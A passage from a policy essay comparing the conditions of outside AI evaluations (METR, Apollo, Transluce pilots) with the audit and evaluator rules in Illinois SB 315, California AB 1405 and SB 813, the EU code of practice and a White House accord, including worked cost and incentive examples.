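In October METR had published a proposal for finding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. METR wrote that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. OpenAI admitted in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than this.

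The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets out minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. An evaluator can point to the standard when a developer offers less, and can report an evaluation's conditions against it so that readers can compare evaluations. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot.

Time is the easiest condition to compare, and by this measure the new agreements are a real improvement. AEF-1 sets 20 business days. Apollo's four months come to more than 80 business days, and Transluce's six weeks come to about 28 if they start on 7 December and the only holidays are Christmas Day and New Year's Day. The Hugging Face investigators had six days on site, and SecureBio had four days with Astra.

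However, extra time doesn't make up for a narrow scope. Apollo may learn a great deal about one part of one training run in eighty days, but nothing about the other parts. AEF-1 also sets only a minimum standard for outside testing in general, so meeting it would not fulfil Altman's promise of something close to an employee's access.

OpenAI's offer to help establish best practices raises the same difficulty as its playbook for evaluators. If the first standard for embedded assessment is based on what OpenAI was willing to allow in its pilots, approved interviewees and unpublishable results could start to seem normal. Reports that list every refused request would make this less likely, because whoever writes the standard could see what the assessors had asked for.

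### Who pays the assessors

Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides on-site equipment and workspace. Like METR, Transluce would therefore lose no fee by publishing something OpenAI disliked. But it has a reason to want another invitation, because it expects a second, broader assessment whose terms aren't settled yet.

An organisation that sends people to OpenAI for weeks without charging must pay their salaries from other sources, which a small evaluator without generous donors may be unable to do. A rule against payment can therefore protect independence but also narrow the pool of evaluators to those with wealthy supporters.

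Staff are also scarce. If Apollo still has roughly the 15 to 20 full-time testers that Brundage and colleagues estimated in January, its pilot commits about a third of them, six people, to one developer for four months. If three more developers asked for the same, Apollo would not have enough testers, even if every developer paid well.

Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But it could still accept a later offer, and a sale at that price would be worth far more than any assessment fee. Readers of Goodfire's findings should know about OpenAI's reported interest, just as Scale AI's customers needed to know about Meta's stake.

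### What Anthropic has done about its own pledge

Anthropic made its pledge first, and so far it has produced more public material. It named Accenture as an embedded evaluator and agreed to METR's investigation of the break-ins during Irregular's tests. It also seems to give its employees much more freedom to share confidential information with METR than Apollo's arrangement at OpenAI provides.

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Boise State Public Radio reports that the assessment raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help, and that some people responded by calling for new regulation. METR was able to publish something about Anthropic that worried people, which is better evidence of independence than the wording of a pledge.

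An investigation of known incidents and a study of research speed each have a defined purpose, while the pledge implied a freedom to look around. It doesn't follow from either project that METR or Accenture has an employee's access, or that Anthropic would be as open about every subject. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* mentions a second essay by Amodei, which sets out what he wants from AI legislation and describes further steps that Anthropic has taken on its own. Those steps are voluntary, and Anthropic can change its mind about them, as OpenAI's critics believe OpenAI already has.

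## Laws and accords that call for outside evaluators

A developer can't withdraw from a law the way Anthropic and OpenAI can withdraw from their pledges. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on outside audits of AI. The European Union had already included a duty to use outside evaluators in a code of practice. Under all of these measures, the developer can still choose its evaluator, which the Gujarat reform stopped audited companies from doing.

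### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the state's AI safety law, on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. The law's definitions and thresholds closely follow earlier laws in California and New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that Illinois is the first state to also require developers to hire an independent auditor. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a broader shift from self-reporting to verification. The shift has been uneven so far, since California left audits optional two months later.

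The duty applies to large frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these as companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue shows reasonably well which companies can afford an audit, but it is a poor guide to whose model is dangerous. A lab that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing could train the world's most powerful model without having to be audited under the act.

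A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee. Illinois doesn't accredit auditors or keep a list of them. The Act requires only that the auditor is competent and has experience of working with experts in frontier AI safety. In practice, the developer will decide whether a candidate meets these requirements, at least until someone challenges its choice.

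Two rules protect the auditor's independence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. The first rule would stop Scale AI from auditing Meta, its part-owner. It is less clear whether the rule would exclude a consulting firm that also earns money by promoting the developer's products.

The second rule bans a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor can still lose repeat business, because a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else the next year. The Act does not require developers to change auditors regularly or to explain why they dropped one.

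The rules on access are stronger. The auditor may see everything she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require her to read the material on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are understandable for a company's most valuable secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding months later.

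Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The Act doesn't let it remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research negotiated a similar protection at OpenAI and can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The Act doesn't give auditors that right.

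State officials can ask for the report too, but the developer may give them the redacted version. The Act contains no procedure for obtaining an unredacted report, but it exempts any that the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so lawmakers apparently expected officials to obtain some.

A developer that skips its audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. The Act has no penalty for an auditor who writes a lenient report, so the penalty *F* in the earlier inequality would have to come from other laws or from damage to her reputation.

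### What the Illinois auditor checks

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the part of the Act that covers safety frameworks and reports, but doesn't have to attack the model. Each large developer's framework must describe how it deals with catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert help with certain weapons, serious crimes committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control.

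The framework must also cover how the developer uses third parties to assess these risks. When the developer releases a new model, it must summarise the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, but the Act sets no minimum.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside biologists will spend 20 days trying to get weapons advice out of each new model, and the auditor finds from the contracts that they had four. She must describe the deviation, explain the reasons for it and make any recommendations she has for improving compliance. If the framework had promised only four days, the same testing would have complied.

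A developer that promises less therefore gives its auditor less to check, as at the 2024 DEF CON event. But it must make its promises public, and if it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This lets outsiders notice if the developer cuts a promise from 20 days to four.

### California: a register of auditors and an official designation

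California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation and audits. AB 1405 regulates who may sell one kind of audit, and SB 813 lets the state recognise evaluators that have demonstrated their expertise. Neither bill requires a developer to hire an auditor or evaluator.

From 1 January 2029, the first law (CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) requires anyone to register with California's Government Operations Agency before offering, selling or carrying out a "covered AI audit". These audits examine the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law. Someone who red-teams a chatbot to find new jailbreaks would probably not need to register, because they aren't checking legal compliance.

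To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits a description of its services, certifications and methods, but nobody tests its skill. The agency publishes these details with a statement that it doesn't endorse the auditor. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules.

The conflict rules are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest by itself.
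- It may not audit work that it materially designed, developed or operated for the client.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role closely involved with the subject of the audit.
- An individual auditor may not seek or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.

An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final law's restriction covers only the audit itself, so an auditor could ask the client for a job days after signing her report. She might hope for that job while writing the report, without telling anyone. Brundage and colleagues wanted a cooling-off period in both directions, but California kept only the one for people moving from the client to the auditor.

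Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, which may make it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market than for a small group of AI researchers.

The auditor must give the client a report that notes any gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. Knowing about these gaps helps people decide how far to trust an audit, but the law doesn't require the client to publish them.

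The register could also be expensive. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The final law allows registration fees that cover the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full estimated cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a small nonprofit might stop doing audits. The agency could charge less and cover the rest with other public money.

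The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft. According to Citizen Portal, which summarises public hearings, the Chamber argued that the profession still lacked objective standards for judging auditors, and that a register without them "will breed distrust". This is a fair objection to a list that anyone can join by filling in forms, since clients may mistake a registration number for a sign of quality.

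The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a public agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". An applicant must provide its qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. This is a form of accreditation, in which a public body judges evaluators' competence before clients rely on them.

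A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in funding that affect its independence. The agency must set procedures for suspending or ending a designation, considering grounds such as conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity.

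The agency has to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, and if one company asks for a rule that favours only itself, its rivals may object. But all the companies have an interest in evaluators who are easy to satisfy, so the safety experts' influence will matter.

### Europe: a duty to test the model

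The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them a way to show this. CSET points out that the code is voluntary, although the Act's requirements are mandatory. The code's safety chapter lists Markus Anderljung, who led the work on the ASPIRE checklist, as a working-group vice-chair.

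According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapter's Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to ensure that independent external evaluators evaluate their models. This is closer to red-teaming than the Illinois audit is, because the evaluators must examine the model itself, although the developer still appoints them.

The chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. A statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples from 2025. There is no revenue test, so being small doesn't exempt a company with a large model.

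Under one of the two exemptions, a developer doesn't need external evaluators if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply with the code. This could avoid a good deal of repeated testing after minor updates. But the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, and two models with the same scores can still have different flaws.

The other exemption applies when a developer cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. It would help a small company that could not find one, and perhaps one that could not afford the evaluator it found. An exempt company avoids the expense but goes without the outside test.

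A generous exemption can also keep evaluators scarce. If developers can easily claim that nobody qualified is available, new evaluators have no assured customers and may never enter the market. The think tank interface proposed exempting developers only if a four-week search failed to find anyone qualified, arguing that this would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they need. It also wanted the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, to accredit evaluators for competence, independence and integrity.

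According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories should publish high-level summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce risks, except for models that count as similarly safe or safer. The public may therefore see the developer's summary of an external evaluation but not the evaluator's own report.

### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

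On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Among other things, each company pledged to work with an external auditor or evaluator of its choice. The accord has no legal force, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

The accord could still have some effect, because journalists and a company's own employees can hold it to a commitment it signed in public. But it is hard to tell when a company has kept that commitment. OpenAI, for instance, counts its embedded-assessor pilot towards the accord, despite the pilot's limits.

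The FRONTIER Act would add to federal law a system of licensed private verifiers chosen by the developers. It is still a bill, so developers have no obligations under it yet.

If Congress passed it, the Illinois audit could change too. Developers can comply with the Illinois law by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated. The federal rules must require independent third-party audits that are substantially equivalent to the Illinois ones or stricter, among other conditions. A federal law with weaker audit requirements would therefore not replace the Illinois audit unless Congress also overrode state law. The White House accord presumably wouldn't qualify either, because it requires nothing.

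### Regulatory markets and lenient overseers

A regulatory market, the idea that Brundage and colleagues cited in 2020, relies on licensed private verifiers. A government decides what results it wants, such as a filter that blocks 99% of requests for weapons instructions. It then licenses several verifiers, and each developer must buy oversight from one of them. The verifiers compete on price and the quality of their methods. The government checks whether their clients achieve the required results and revokes the licence of any verifier whose clients don't.

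The system has three attractions. Private overseers can match the salaries AI specialists earn elsewhere, which government departments often can't. They can also change a test as soon as someone discovers a new attack. Legislation is much slower. The first Illinois audits will come about 18 months after the governor signed the law, and California's register may take more than two years. Finally, developers rather than taxpayers pay for the oversight, through fees.

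The main objection is that developers will prefer the least demanding overseer, as banks did with credit-rating agencies. If one of six overseers is known to be lenient, it may attract most of the clients, and the other five will have to relax their standards or lose business.

Supporters can reply that the government would revoke the lenient overseer's licence, which works if failures are common enough to count. If disasters are rare, the government might not notice the problem until it was too late. Suppose a strict overseer's clients have a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and a lenient one's have a 2% chance. After five years, the strict overseer has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 90% chance, so the government could learn almost nothing from their records about which to trust.

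The government would have to inspect the overseers' work directly, for instance by repeating a sample of their tests, so it would need some of the expertise it had hoped to leave to the private sector. A regulatory market could still work, because checking a sample takes fewer experts than testing every model, but it can't replace public expertise altogether.

California's SB 813 was originally much closer to a regulatory market. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists an organisation called Fathom as the bill's source. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises the earlier versions, in which the attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models. If someone sued a developer for injury or property damage caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff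 proved otherwise. Making a favourable certificate less valuable is another way to discourage leniency.

Legislators removed that presumption. Under the final law, a developer's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer has a 10% chance of facing a $200 million lawsuit and a 50% chance of losing it if sued. A certificate that reduced its chance of losing to 20% would be worth $6 million, while an audit that reduced it only to 45% would be worth $1 million. The developer would have much less reason to look for a lenient evaluator in the second case.

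It would also have less reason to hire an evaluator, since SB 813 doesn't require it. Illinois took the opposite approach, requiring an audit but not officially recognising auditors. A state could combine the two and require an annual audit by a designated organisation. But developers could still shop around among the designated organisations unless the state also assigned the auditors.

### Two developers under the same rules

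Suppose two companies have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and offer it in Illinois, California and Europe. One had revenue of $600 million last year. The other had $20 million and paid for its training run with investors' money. The table shows what each would have to do once the state laws are fully in force.

| Instrument | Developer with $600 million | Developer with $20 million |
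|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A safety framework and a yearly outside audit, at its own expense, plus a share of the state's administrative costs | No audit; a basic transparency report for each new model and prompt reports of serious incidents |
| California AB 1405 | No duty to have an audit; must use a registered auditor if it buys a covered one | The same |
| California SB 813 | No duty; can pay a designated organisation to assess it | The same |
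| EU code, if it signs | External evaluators, presumably at its own expense, unless an exemption applies | The same, though it may find it easier to show that it can't appoint anyone |
| White House accord | Nothing unless it signs; then an external auditor or evaluator of its choice | The same |
| FRONTIER Act | Nothing while it remains a bill | Nothing while it remains a bill |

Illinois audits have no established price. If one cost $1 million, that would be about 0.17% of the larger company's revenue and 5% of the smaller one's. The revenue threshold therefore spares the smaller company a heavy expense, but the smaller company's model could be just as dangerous, and none of the American measures offers that company a free outside test.

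The Illinois penalty might not deter the larger company much. If its audit cost $2 million, the company would save money by skipping the first one and paying the maximum $1 million penalty. That saving would not be certain, because the state might penalise the missing report as a separate violation. The next year, the maximum for a single violation would be $3 million, so the audit would be cheaper.

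The smaller company might want an audit anyway to reassure its customers. California's designation could then help it find a competent evaluator, which a company without AI safety staff may struggle to do alone. But it would pay the market rate, and the state laws don't provide for small developers to share an evaluator or split the cost.

Few companies with $20 million in revenue train models this large. Most build products on a model that someone else trained, as the developer of the pharmacy chatbot might. Such a company would probably have no duties under any of these measures, although the Illinois law may unintentionally create an exception. It counts the computing used for a model's original training as well as for later changes, so a small company that fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model might have to publish a transparency report. The company still wouldn't have to let outsiders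 test its chatbot before release.
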